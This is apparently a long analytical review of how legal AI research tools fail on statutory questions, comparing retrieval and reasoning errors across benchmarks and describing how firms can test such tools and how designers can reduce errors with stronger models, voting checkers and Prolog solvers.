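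However, the other eleven results are weak evidence that the harder questions made no difference, because with samples this small the tests could easily miss a drop of ten points. The tests also cover only the conclusion of each answer. The share of answers with fully correct reasoning fell in all six RAG pairings, for example from 53% to 29% for Claude Opus 4.5 with embeddings.

That fall is difficult to interpret. A model has to get more right to reason perfectly about several provisions, and the search may not have returned all of them. Prior and colleagues didn't test a setting that supplied the gold provisions, so their results can't separate these explanations.

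### Comparing retrieved and gold passages

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) included gold passages. It contains about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from US bar exams and practice exams, and 6,853 yes-or-no questions on state housing statutes. Law students and researchers identified the supporting law for many of the bar exam questions and for the housing questions. The passages for the practice exams came from published answer explanations.

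The retrieved passages in the table come from the largest embedding model in the study, which searched with an expanded version of the question. The next part explains the expansion.

| Questions | Model | No passage | Retrieved passage | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Bar exam | GPT-4o mini | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Bar exam | Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | Not tested | 68.8% |
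| Housing | Llama 3 8B | 58.8% | 69.0% | 75.3% |
| Housing | GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% |

Retrieval helped much more on the housing questions than on the bar exam. On the housing questions, GPT-4o mini did no better than chance without a statute, gained more than 23 points from retrieval, and gained another six when given the gold passage. On the bar exam, the retrieved passage made almost no difference, and the model got 37% of the questions wrong even with the gold passage.

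Better search also helps less when the model can't use the right passage. The gold passage raised Llama 3 8B's bar exam score by about 20 points. If an improved search found that passage for another 10% of questions, the expected gain would be about two points (0.10 × 20). A developer who saw only the final score might conclude that the search improvement had failed.

These models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. Given the same gold passages, Llama 3 70B scored 11 points higher than the 8B version, which suggests that many of the remaining errors came from the models' limited ability. Other errors may come from the passages themselves. For the older bar exams, a law student chose a passage that "helps or supports" the correct answer, and it may not contain every rule the question needs.

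Grading can also inflate the number of errors that remain when a model is given gold material. *CanLegalRAGBench* examined 25 claims that an automatic grader had marked as absent from the reference answer. A Qwen model had made these claims with the correct documents in its prompt. Only two were unsupported by the documents. Six were just too detailed, two were in the reference answer after all, and one was relevant but missing from it. The sample is tiny, but it shows that failing to match a reference answer is not always a reasoning error.

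*GPBam* (2026) is a benchmark of German public law exams in which models write a full legal opinion. Supplying the provisions cited in the reference solution raised the scores of seven models by only two to six points. The prompts contained 91.3% of those provisions, but no model cited even half of what it received. Scores were at most 3.3 points higher than with ordinary retrieval.

The result suggests that finding the statutes is not the main obstacle in these exams. Low scores could reflect mistakes in applying the provisions, but they could also reflect poor knowledge of the legal doctrine that an exam opinion needs and the statutes don't contain, or a failure to argue in the style that examiners reward.

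A model can score lower with retrieved passages than with gold passages even when the search found the right one, because irrelevant passages can distract it. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about visual evidence in long documents, measured this effect outside law. Compared with their scores on the gold pages alone, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the top three results included every gold page, and 35 to 39 points lower when a gold page was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when it had every gold page. In most of the Gemini models' errors with every gold page retrieved, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

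### Finding the law as a reasoning task

The experiments so far treat search and reasoning as separate, but a search can fail because the tool did not identify the legal issue, as the airline question in the Stanford test suggested.

Zheng and colleagues compared the words in each question with those in its gold passage to measure how far the question's facts were from the governing rule. On a scale where 0 means no shared vocabulary, average similarity was 0.07 for the bar exam and 0.27 for Natural Questions, a widely used test of general knowledge. Keyword search put the gold passage in its top ten results for 5% of bar exam questions, compared with 40% for Natural Questions.

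One bar exam question concerns a newspaper that accurately reports old rumors about who a woman's father is. She sues for invasion of privacy. The gold passage explains the defenses to a claim for public disclosure of private facts and states that truth is not one of them. The question does not name that type of claim.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issue and list possible rules, then added its response to the search query. For the newspaper question, GPT-3.5 named "public disclosure of private facts", which brought the query closer to the gold passage. It also wrongly suggested that truth might be a defense. The reasoning was good enough to help find the rule but not to apply it. Reading the gold passage could have corrected the mistake.

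This method raised keyword search's success rate on the bar exam questions from 5.0% to 11.3%. It also raised the share of housing questions with at least one relevant statute in the top ten results from 40.8% to 51.1%. Simply paraphrasing the bar exam questions did not help. The largest embedding model gained nothing on the bar exam, perhaps because it had already been trained to follow more complex search requests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that retrievers must also be able to reason.

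As further support, *GPBam* found that having a model name the relevant provisions and then looking them up by exact reference found more of the cited provisions than searching did, except in state law. The model's legal knowledge helped identify provisions, a task usually left to the search step.

A failure of legal reasoning can cause a retrieval error, which makes errors harder to classify. For example, if a tool fails to recognize a privacy claim, it may search for the wrong rule and answer without the text it needs. The best remedy might then be a stronger model to write the search query. Butler and Butler's results show that a better embedding model can also help, even when a question and its answer share few words.

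### When one of two provisions is missing

A search may find a rule but miss the provision that defines its terms. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do in that situation, using South Korean fire-safety law. An article in one decree treats a floor as "windowless" if its openings total no more than 1/30 of the floor area. The article refers to another decree for the method of measuring floor area, which is to measure from the centerlines of the walls.

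Chae and colleagues used 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each written to need two linked provisions. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and the researchers removed more than a thousand that a model could answer from one provision alone. The correct response is the substantive answer when the prompt contains both provisions, and "Cannot be determined with the given information" when it contains only one.

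| Model | Correct with no provisions | Correctly abstained with one | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 52.3% | 81.7% |
| HyperCLOVA X 14B | 65.1% | 43.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 54.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 72.1% | 85.2% |

When a provision was missing, GPT-4o answered 28% of the questions instead of abstaining, and the four other models answered 46% to 57%. Accuracy with complete text poorly predicted how often a model would abstain. HyperCLOVA X scored within two points of the best model when it had both provisions but abstained least often when one was missing.

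Chae and colleagues also trained the two Qwen3 models further on legal text. The models became more accurate when given either no provisions or both, but they abstained less often when one was missing. Specialized legal training can therefore raise a model's score on an ordinary test while making it less safe when the search step fails.

Some of the answers counted as failures may have been legally correct. The models answered more than half the questions correctly without being given any provisions, so they probably remembered some of the missing definitions. A user would still have no source to check the answer against. All five models are outdated, and the results don't show how often current ones make this mistake.

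Search methods often miss relevant provisions in this area of law. Chae and colleagues tested several on 876 questions that the National Fire Agency had answered through a public petition website. The best method put only 55% of the relevant provisions among its top ten results.

*CALRK-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for other Korean legal questions. In its 279 multiple-choice items, built from 22 consultation cases, the model must decide whether the supplied statutes are sufficient and, if not, choose the missing one. This is closer to what a research tool has to do, since the tool can search again if it detects that a statute is missing.

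### A randomized trial of two kinds of tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examined how such tools affect people's work. The 127 participating law students each completed six assignments in late 2024, including a legal memo, a client email and an analysis of a complaint. They did two with Vincent AI (a RAG tool from the legal publisher vLex), two with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model) and two without AI. Random assignment determined which students used which tool for each task.

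Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview, and four without AI. These numbers are too small to support a firm ranking. If each of the 15 hallucinations in the o1-preview and no-AI groups had been equally likely to occur in either group, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time.

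The reasoning model improved legal analysis more than Vincent AI did, significantly raising graders' scores for analysis in three of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that the model also raised overall quality by about 10% to 28% in four assignments, compared with 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. Vincent AI mostly improved clarity, organization and professionalism.

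Neither tool consistently improved accuracy, and Vincent AI lowered it in one assignment. The o1-preview model improved accuracy only in the complaint analysis, where students worked from a single provided document. This result fits the idea that a reasoning model is most useful when it has the text it needs, but it comes from only one assignment.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* treats the trial as evidence that a tool's architecture matters. The trial can't isolate that effect, because the two tools differed in their underlying model as well as in whether they searched legal sources. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024) records that Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to test the same model with and without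 retrieval.

The students could also check and correct what the tools produced, so hallucinations were counted in the finished work rather than in the raw answers. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could bring larger benefits than either alone. The trial did not test this combination, which legal tools have since adopted.

### How much error each design assigns to reasoning

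Two of the experiments allow a rough calculation of the share of errors due to reasoning. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, this share is the error rate with the gold passage divided by the error rate with the retrieved passage. Butler and Butler did not test gold passages alone, but the results with their best embedding model can stand in for that test. That model still missed 14% of the gold passages, so some of the remaining errors may be retrieval errors.

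| Experiment | Wrong with ordinary search | Wrong with better search or gold passage | Share left for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Butler, average of both models | 24.8% | 6.0% | At most about 24% |
| Zheng and colleagues, bar exam, GPT-4o mini | 49.8% | 37.2% | About 75% |
| Zheng and colleagues, housing, GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 22.0% | About 78% |

Zheng and colleagues' figures are probably too high, because they also include errors caused by incomplete gold passages. Magesh and colleagues' results for three commercial tools fall in between: reasoning errors contributed to 28% to 61% of hallucinated answers, depending on the tool. These percentages are not directly comparable, because one answer can have several causes.

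The other experiments don't show what share of errors comes from retrieval. Prior and colleagues never supplied the gold provisions, and the trial changed the model and the search together. Chae and colleagues found error rates of 14% to 21% when models were given both provisions, but did not have the models answer from real search results. *GPBam* suggests problems other than retrieval, but it reports an exam score rather than an error count.

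Part of the difference between 24% and 75% comes from the models and the questions. Butler and Butler gave two frontier models questions that one passage could answer. Zheng and colleagues gave a much weaker model bar exam questions that required applying a rule to a detailed set of facts. Weaker models and questions with more steps both lead to more errors after the search has succeeded.

The quality of the search matters just as much, because reasoning's share rises when retrieval improves, even if the model reasons no better. GPT-4o's results on the fire-safety questions illustrate this. It was wrong 14.8% of the time with both provisions and failed to abstain 27.9% of the time with one. If a search misses the second provision for a fraction m of the questions, the total error rate is:

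(1 − m) × 14.8% + m × 27.9%

If the search misses the relevant passage 50% of the time, the total error rate is about 21%, and reasoning errors make up 35% of that total. If the search misses the passage only 10% of the time, the total falls to about 16%, but reasoning errors make up 83% of it. Butler and Butler saw the same shift when they switched to their best embedding model.

A finding that retrieval or reasoning causes most of a tool's errors applies only to the combination of search method, model and questions tested. For comparing tools, it is more useful to measure how often the search finds all the provisions a question needs and, separately, how often the model answers correctly when it has them. For statutes, the second rate should be measured on questions that need several provisions. Legal RAG Bench was designed to avoid such questions.

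## Measuring the error rate of a tool on statutory questions

A published error rate, such as the 17% to 33% from the 2024 Stanford test, applies to one version of a tool and to questions that someone else chose. A firm that wants to know how often a tool gets the firm's statutory questions wrong has to run its own test. It will face the same choices that make published results differ so much.

### Setting up a test

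The best test questions are ones the practice has already researched and answered. They should include some that need several provisions, some on recently amended law, and a few with a false premise or no answer in the tool's database.

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 comparison of legal research products by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, did this on a larger scale. Vals AI collected 200 questions from US law firms, along with reference answers and the sources each answer should cite. The vendors did not see the questions in advance.

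Evaluators have to set the grading rule before they read the answers, because statutes produce many borderline cases. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* gives the example of Michigan, whose code still contains a method of calculating unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. A tool that says Michigan uses this method is right only if expired provisions count. In Utah, the agency cannot recover attorney fees if its own error caused an overpayment, but the claimant still has to repay the overpayment. A question about whether Utah "waives recovery" therefore needs a rule for partial waivers.

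Partial credit makes scores harder to interpret. Vals AI gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, with two points for a correct conclusion that contained minor errors. An average of 80%, or 2.4 points, could come from 80% perfect answers and 20% that earned no points, or from 40% perfect answers and 60% with minor errors. A firm should record the number of seriously wrong answers separately.

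Graders should not know which tool produced an answer. Vals AI removed links to vendors' own databases, had at least two lawyers or law librarians score each answer, and sent answers that received a zero to a third grader. If the tool displays the passages it retrieved, graders can count retrieval and reasoning errors separately.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions without an error. If its true error rate were 3%, the probability of this happening would be:

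0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

A perfect score on 100 questions rules out only error rates above about 3%, by the usual 5% standard. Dividing three by the number of questions approximates this limit, so ruling out error rates above 1% takes about 300 questions without an error.

If the tool gets ten of the 100 questions wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. A tool with a true rate of 4.9% would make ten or more errors about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 17.6% would make ten or fewer about as often. With 40 errors in 400 questions, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%.

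These ranges assume that the questions are independent and represent the firm's work. Ten questions about the same section provide less information than ten about different sections, because one misreading of that section could make the tool answer all ten incorrectly.

A comparison of two tools should give both the same questions and focus on those that only one gets wrong. Suppose tool A alone fails on 12 questions and tool B alone fails on four. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that B is better.

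### Wrong answers and wrong claims

An error rate can be the share of answers that contain an error or the share of individual claims that are wrong, and the two can differ widely. Das and colleagues measured both for eight RAG systems, using 149 questions on the GDPR and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the results for GPT-5 with BM25, a standard keyword search method.

| | GDPR | Civil code |
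|---|---|---|
| Average claims per answer | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 30 of 149 (20.1%) | 14 of 168 (8.3%) |
| Total unsupported claims | 51 | 20 |
| Share of all claims | About 1.9% | About 1.6% |

The published claim rates are slightly lower, at 1.5% and 1.2%, because Das and colleagues averaged the rates of individual answers instead of pooling all the claims.

Both kinds of rate are accurate, because longer answers have more chances to fail. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the share of GDPR answers with at least one would be:

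1 − 0.985¹⁷·⁹ ≈ 24%

The same calculation for the civil code gives about 9%. The actual figures are a little lower, partly because some answers contained several unsupported claims.

The answer rate is more useful to a lawyer who will rely on the whole answer, because one false statement about a deadline can cause harm. The claim rate allows fairer comparisons between long and short answers, but a tool can lower it by adding safe, obvious statements. A test should report both rates and the average number of claims per answer.

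The civil-code figures are also inconsistent. Das and colleagues found unsupported claims in 8.3% of answers, but claims that the evidence contradicted in 16.6%. Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The two measures may have used different reference texts or labels, which makes the 8.3% less certain.

### False premises and lay users

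One question in the study asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims on the 13 false-premise questions in the main test, but with so few questions, its true rate could still be about 20%. A legal expert wrote 142 new questions for a second test. On the GDPR, the same system made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions and 16% of its answers to general research questions. On the civil code, the rates were 32% and 31%.

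The expert's questions changed the overall results too. GPT-5 with keyword search had an unsupported claim in 34% of its civil-code answers (plausible range about 23% to 46%), up from 8% (about 5% to 14%), although its answers were shorter. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 with embeddings did much better on these questions, at 4% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code. Das and colleagues emphasize that the general trends held, but a firm choosing between these systems could have reached opposite conclusions from the two sets of questions.

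They also labeled each question in the main test as typical of a legal expert, a civil officer or an ordinary citizen, and concluded that non-experts' questions were especially difficult. This was true for some weaker systems. Llama 3.1 8B with keyword search, for example, made unsupported claims in 80% of its answers to citizens' civil-code questions and 26% of its answers to experts' questions.

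GPT-5 with keyword search showed the reverse effect, with rates of 3% for citizens and 12% for experts on the civil code, and 0% and 23% on the GDPR. Many of the citizens' questions were about simple facts, such as the minimum age of consent for data processing, while the experts' questions required more interpretation. The comparison therefore does not show how the systems respond when a layperson and a lawyer ask about the same problem.

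### False references in Japanese exam answers

A test can also measure how often a model's references to legal sources are hallucinated. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three models write 189 answers to long exam problems. A law graduate then checked every reference to a statute or precedent. Of the 2,575 references to statutes, 14.8% were hallucinated, compared with 66.9% of the 441 references to precedents.

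A reference counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match a real source, or if a quotation contradicted the source. Real provisions applied to the wrong facts did not count, so the statute figure understates the number of bad references.

The table combines statutes and precedents, which the study did not separate by model. Each cell covers 21 answers.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and relevant statutes |
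|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% (236 of 681) | 30.8% (177 of 574) | 22.8% (126 of 552) |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% (12 of 103) | 11.5% (16 of 139) | 10.2% (17 of 166) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% (21 of 144) | 17.6% (53 of 301) | 5.1% (18 of 356) |

Supplying the statutes lowered the rate for all three models. Among the answers that experts commented on, it also reduced the share criticized for missing or incorrect statutes from 34% to 17%. The share criticized for how they applied the law to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%.

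GPT-4o had a low rate but was not the best model. It cited only about five sources per answer when given the question alone, against 32 for o3, and the experts gave it an average of 16 points out of 100, against 30 for o3. All three models are now old, so the percentages are poor estimates for current ones.

### LaborBench and its questions

The largest test of tools on US statutes covers unemployment insurance law. Lawyers at the Department of Labor spend about six months a year updating a 200-page comparison of state laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions and answers. They also added yes-or-no questions, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal statute.

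Five models answered the yes-or-no questions. Adding a search of state statutes and regulations raised average accuracy from 54% to 66%, and the most accurate combination reached 72%. The systems found 81% of the cases where the right answer was "yes", but only 57% of their "yes" answers were correct.

Hariri and Ho also checked 30 outputs by hand. The right provision was among the top five search results 93% of the time, but even then accuracy was only 77%. With so few outputs, the true accuracy in those cases could be from about 60% to 90%. The result still suggests that better search alone would not have fixed these systems.

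### How STARA works

Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, designed the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to find every provision on a topic. Before any search, software divides a legal code into its smallest numbered parts, then combines or splits them into chunks of about 1,000 words. It adds up to four kinds of context to each chunk:

- a heading that shows its place in the code's hierarchy
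- definitions of the terms it uses, including definitions from distant sections
- the opening words of a list or sentence that began in a parent provision
- later text that changes its meaning, such as a proviso.

For example, one paragraph of a federal statute refers to cost savings from transferring agencies "to the Corporation". The paragraph alone does not identify the corporation or show why the savings matter. STARA adds the definition, which names the US International Development Finance Corporation, and the opening words, which require the President to send Congress a reorganization plan. An ordinary RAG system retrieved the neighboring paragraphs but not the definition or the opening words.

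When a user asks a question, a language model turns it into detailed criteria. A keyword filter removes provisions that are probably irrelevant. A model then reads each remaining provision and decides whether it meets the criteria. This often means reading several thousand provisions instead of the usual top few.

Surani and colleagues tested how much the added context helped STARA find federal crimes. With better prompts but no added context, 76% of the provisions it selected were crimes. Adding the opening words and later text raised this to 96%, and adding headings, definitions and cross-references raised it to 98%. The share of provisions for which it correctly described the offense, its severity and the penalty rose from 32% to 70% and then 76%. The researchers checked only 50 provisions for each version, so the final increase in each measure could be due to chance.

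In the same test, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys tool found 7% of the known crimes and cited 121 provisions that do not exist. STARA found 99.8% of the crimes. According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA covers the statutory codes of all 50 states but is available only in a closed test version.

### STARA, Westlaw and Lexis+ on LaborBench

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* compared STARA with the survey tools from Westlaw and Lexis+ on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench.

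| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were correct | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The figures for the first four systems imply that the answer in the original key was "yes" for about 42% of the questions. Answering "no" every time would therefore have scored about 58%, the same as Westlaw AI.

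Most of Westlaw AI's errors were "yes" answers based on related but irrelevant provisions. One question was whether a state can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. The correct answer for Alaska is "no", but the tool answered "yes" and cited four real provisions on child support, payments between states, overpaid unemployment benefits and food stamp collection, none of which authorizes the deduction. It also invented rules, including a 120-day deadline for voluntary contributions that is not in the Tennessee statute it cited.

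Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut definitions they gave the other tools. This probably lowered its score on the more complicated questions, but real users face the same limit.

Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem and missed most of the states where the answer was "yes". It also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those 24 rose from 66% to 83%. A firm should therefore test a tool the way its lawyers will use it.

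In one of its remaining errors, STARA misread a Michigan law on sharing food stamp information as permission to deduct overpayments. It also missed 69 cases where the correct answer was "yes". Its keyword filters had removed some of the relevant provisions, and other rules existed only in regulations, which STARA did not search.

### Why the corrected score was higher

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that were wrong according to the Department of Labor's comparison. The researchers checked all of them against the statutes and found that 135 were correct. California's code, for example, allows the state to waive repayment when an employer induced the overpayment, but the comparison listed only financial hardship. Of the other 46 answers, 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired provisions, and two cited the wrong state's law.

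Those 135 answers make up 8.2% of the 1,647 questions, which accounts for the rise from 83% to 92% after rounding. The rise reflects errors in the original answer key rather than any improvement in STARA.

The corrected score is not directly comparable with the commercial tools' scores, which the researchers did not correct. On three questions that they checked for all the tools, five of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were right. If the same share of all 596 were right, its accuracy would rise by about four percentage points, to 62%. Lexis+ AI's corrected score could be higher or lower, because it could gain where it had found a missing provision but lose where it had also overlooked one.

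Even 92% may be slightly too high, since the researchers did not recheck cases where STARA and the official comparison both found nothing. Some of the researchers had also helped develop STARA. The gap between STARA and the commercial tools is too large for these problems to explain, but it was measured in a single area of law.

A firm that tests a tool should expect mistakes in its own answer key. When the tool disagrees with the key, someone should check the statute before counting an error. They should also check a sample of answers that agree with the key, because reviewing only the disagreements tends to raise the tool's score.

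### Tests of current products and models

In the Vals AI study, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% on accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. With about 200 questions, sampling error alone could shift each score by around five points in either direction, so the differences are too small to rank the products by accuracy. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on citing relevant and valid sources.

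Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The answer was three, including Colorado, which had repealed its law effective July 2025. None of the legal products found Colorado's law.

Vals AI's results do not cover the largest publishers, and vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores make the market look better than it is. Vals AI also told the tools which jurisdiction to search and disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

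Newer tests mostly cover models rather than legal products, so they do not measure a vendor's database or search step. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in Vals AI's *LegalBench* results from October 2026, scoring 88.6% on mostly short reasoning tasks. Later that month, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 75.4%, on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law.

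Completing whole tasks is harder. In November 2026, Vals AI ran a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey that tests models as agents doing legal work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5% and ranked 37th. The published scores differ by multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each task was graded pass or fail, so the 5% is not comparable with an average that gives partial credit.

Another November test covered the needs of people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models met 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, and did better at explaining the law. A firm or legal aid office that uses a tool with the public should therefore test referrals separately from explanations of the law.

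## Designing a tool that makes fewer reasoning errors

Developers can reduce reasoning errors in several ways, such as choosing a better model or having a separate program apply the rules. Each addresses a different kind of mistake, and some introduce new ones.

### A stronger model

The simplest change is to use a model that reasons better. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a system that searches the Japanese Civil Code and answers yes-or-no bar exam questions. At COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing, it answered 65 of 82 questions correctly with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. After the competition, the larger Qwen3-235B answered 75 correctly from the same retrieved articles, with a prompt asking for the issue, the rule, its application and the conclusion.

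They changed the model and the prompt together, but most of the gain probably came from the model. On 258 other questions, with the right articles supplied, Qwen3-235B scored 84.5% with that prompt and 84.1% with their standard one, a difference of one question.

A more elaborate system built around the weaker model, which combined several search methods and chose among repeated answers by vote, produced 62 correct answers, three fewer than the simpler version.

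### Retrieval that follows references and definitions

Even a strong model can miss a definition that the search step did not supply. Alshehri and colleagues handle cross-references with a simple pattern search. When a retrieved article cites another by number, the software adds the cited article, which typically expands ten articles to between 11 and 17. This search would miss the definition of a term that appears without a section number, such as "taxable income" in SARA. STARA covers that case by attaching definitions to each chunk.

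In another method, a model writes a short note about each chunk's context before the software indexes the chunk. For the Danish rule on police costs, the note could describe what paragraph 4(1) covers. Jalocha and Michelsen used this method in their tests. They attribute the passages it still missed to the model that writes the notes rather than to the search.

### Explicit steps

Designers can try to prevent skipped steps by prompting the model to list a provision's requirements, check each one against the facts and then look for exceptions. Models need some room to write out intermediate steps, since GPT-5.2 did very badly on SARA's tax amounts when it could return only a number.

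Detailed instructions may add little beyond that. In tests by Alshehri and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.2% with a short prompt asking for a yes or no and 80.6% with a prompt requiring a six-step procedure. These questions were short, so a procedure might help more with a long chain of provisions. Detailed instructions can also create new errors. For example, a prompt about nested exceptions led Claude Opus 4.6 to approve 20 unqualified applicants.

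A reviewer can check the steps a model writes out, but those steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A sound explanation is therefore weaker evidence of correct reasoning than a record of a program applying each rule.

### A second model as checker

A checker is most useful when it makes different errors from the first model. Alshehri and colleagues found that pairs of models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for pairs from the same family. A majority vote among nine combinations of model and prompt, drawn from three families, scored 91.9% on the 258 questions. The best single combination scored 84.9%, and the best vote among three prompts for one model scored 87.2%.

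The researchers selected the nine combinations using those same 258 questions, which probably inflated the 91.9%. The vote still got 77 of the competition's 82 new questions right. Another version, in which three models reconsidered close votes, got 79 right and tied for the highest score.

Voting cannot correct an error that most of the models share. On one question, all nine combinations missed the difference between "all" and "any". Weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. When the prompt contained irrelevant articles from a search, the nine-way vote got 71 of 82 questions right, four fewer than Qwen3-235B alone.

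### How a symbolic solver applies a rule

A symbolic solver derives conclusions mechanically from rules written in a formal language. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites early work that took this approach, encoding the British Nationality Act in Prolog. In a modern tool, a language model translates the client's facts into Prolog, and the solver applies the statutory rules to them.

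Alice's tax case included a $2,000 exemption for her husband Bob under § 151(b). A simplified version of that rule looks like this:

```
:- dynamic joint_return/3, has_income/2, dependent/2.

spouse_exemption(Taxpayer, Spouse, Year, 2000) :-
    married(Taxpayer, Spouse, Year),
    \+ joint_return(Taxpayer, Spouse, Year),
    \+ has_income(Spouse, Year),
    \+ dependent(Spouse, Year).
```

The first line lists three kinds of fact that may be absent. In the rule, `:-` means "if" and `\+` means "Prolog cannot prove that". The taxpayer gets $2,000 if the couple is married and Prolog cannot prove that they filed jointly, that the spouse had income or that the spouse was someone's dependent.

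The language model supplies the facts:

```
married(alice, bob, 2017).
has_income(alice, 2017).
```

The tool then asks for the amount, and Prolog returns it:

```
?- spouse_exemption(alice, bob, 2017, Amount).
Amount = 2000.
```

Prolog matches the names and the year to the rule and checks the four conditions in order. It cannot skip an exception written into the rule, and a reviewer can trace every step.

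However, a solver checks the deduction but not the translation. If Bob had earned $10,000 and the language model left that out, Prolog would find no income for him and still return $2,000, which would be wrong even though the derivation was valid.

Computer-checked proofs in mathematics have the same limit. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The limit matters more in a legal tool because it has to translate new facts into formal terms for every client.

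The tool also has to run the solver rather than rely on a language model to predict its result. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to translate contract clauses into logic and report what a solver would conclude. All five sometimes reported a definite result when the real solver found that the clause did not settle the question. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate was 28.6% when the researchers excluded invalid inputs.

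### Results with a solver on SARA

Kordjamshidi and colleagues had twelve models translate SARA's cases into Prolog facts, then ran those facts with the rules SARA's creators had written by hand. The table compares the results with the same models' direct answers.

| Model | Tax amount, direct | Tax amount, solver | Entailment, direct | Entailment, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
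| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 87.5% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 83.3% | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 81.3% | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 82.0% |

With the solver, all twelve models did better on tax amounts and worse on entailment. GPT-4o improved by 72 points on tax amounts, which suggests that it could read the facts but not do the calculation. Stronger models gained less, and GPT-5.1 improved by only a single case.

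The entailment losses came from questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 92% to 80% on these questions, but only from 99% to 98% on those that needed arithmetic. Since SARA's handwritten facts and rules produce the correct answer to every question, the errors probably come from the models' translations. For example, a fact about a son in SARA's format lists the child first and the parent second, so swapping them reverses the relationship.

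Accuracy also fell less with the solver when the researchers changed the numbers in both the statute and the facts. Average accuracy on tax amounts fell from 83% to 80% with the solver and from 58% to 50% for direct answers. However, o4-mini dropped from 85% to 70% even with the solver.

Much of this stability follows from the design. The researchers themselves updated the Prolog rules, so the models did not have to read or apply the changed statute. The same rules produced the answer key, so any wrong answer caused by a mistake in them would have counted as correct.

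The main limitation is that people had already written the statute in Prolog. To do so, they had to work out how its definitions, exceptions and cross-references fit together, which is the hardest part of reading it. The results support using a solver where experts have encoded the law and keep it up to date, but they do not show that a model can formalize an unfamiliar statute.

### Declining to answer, and what it saves

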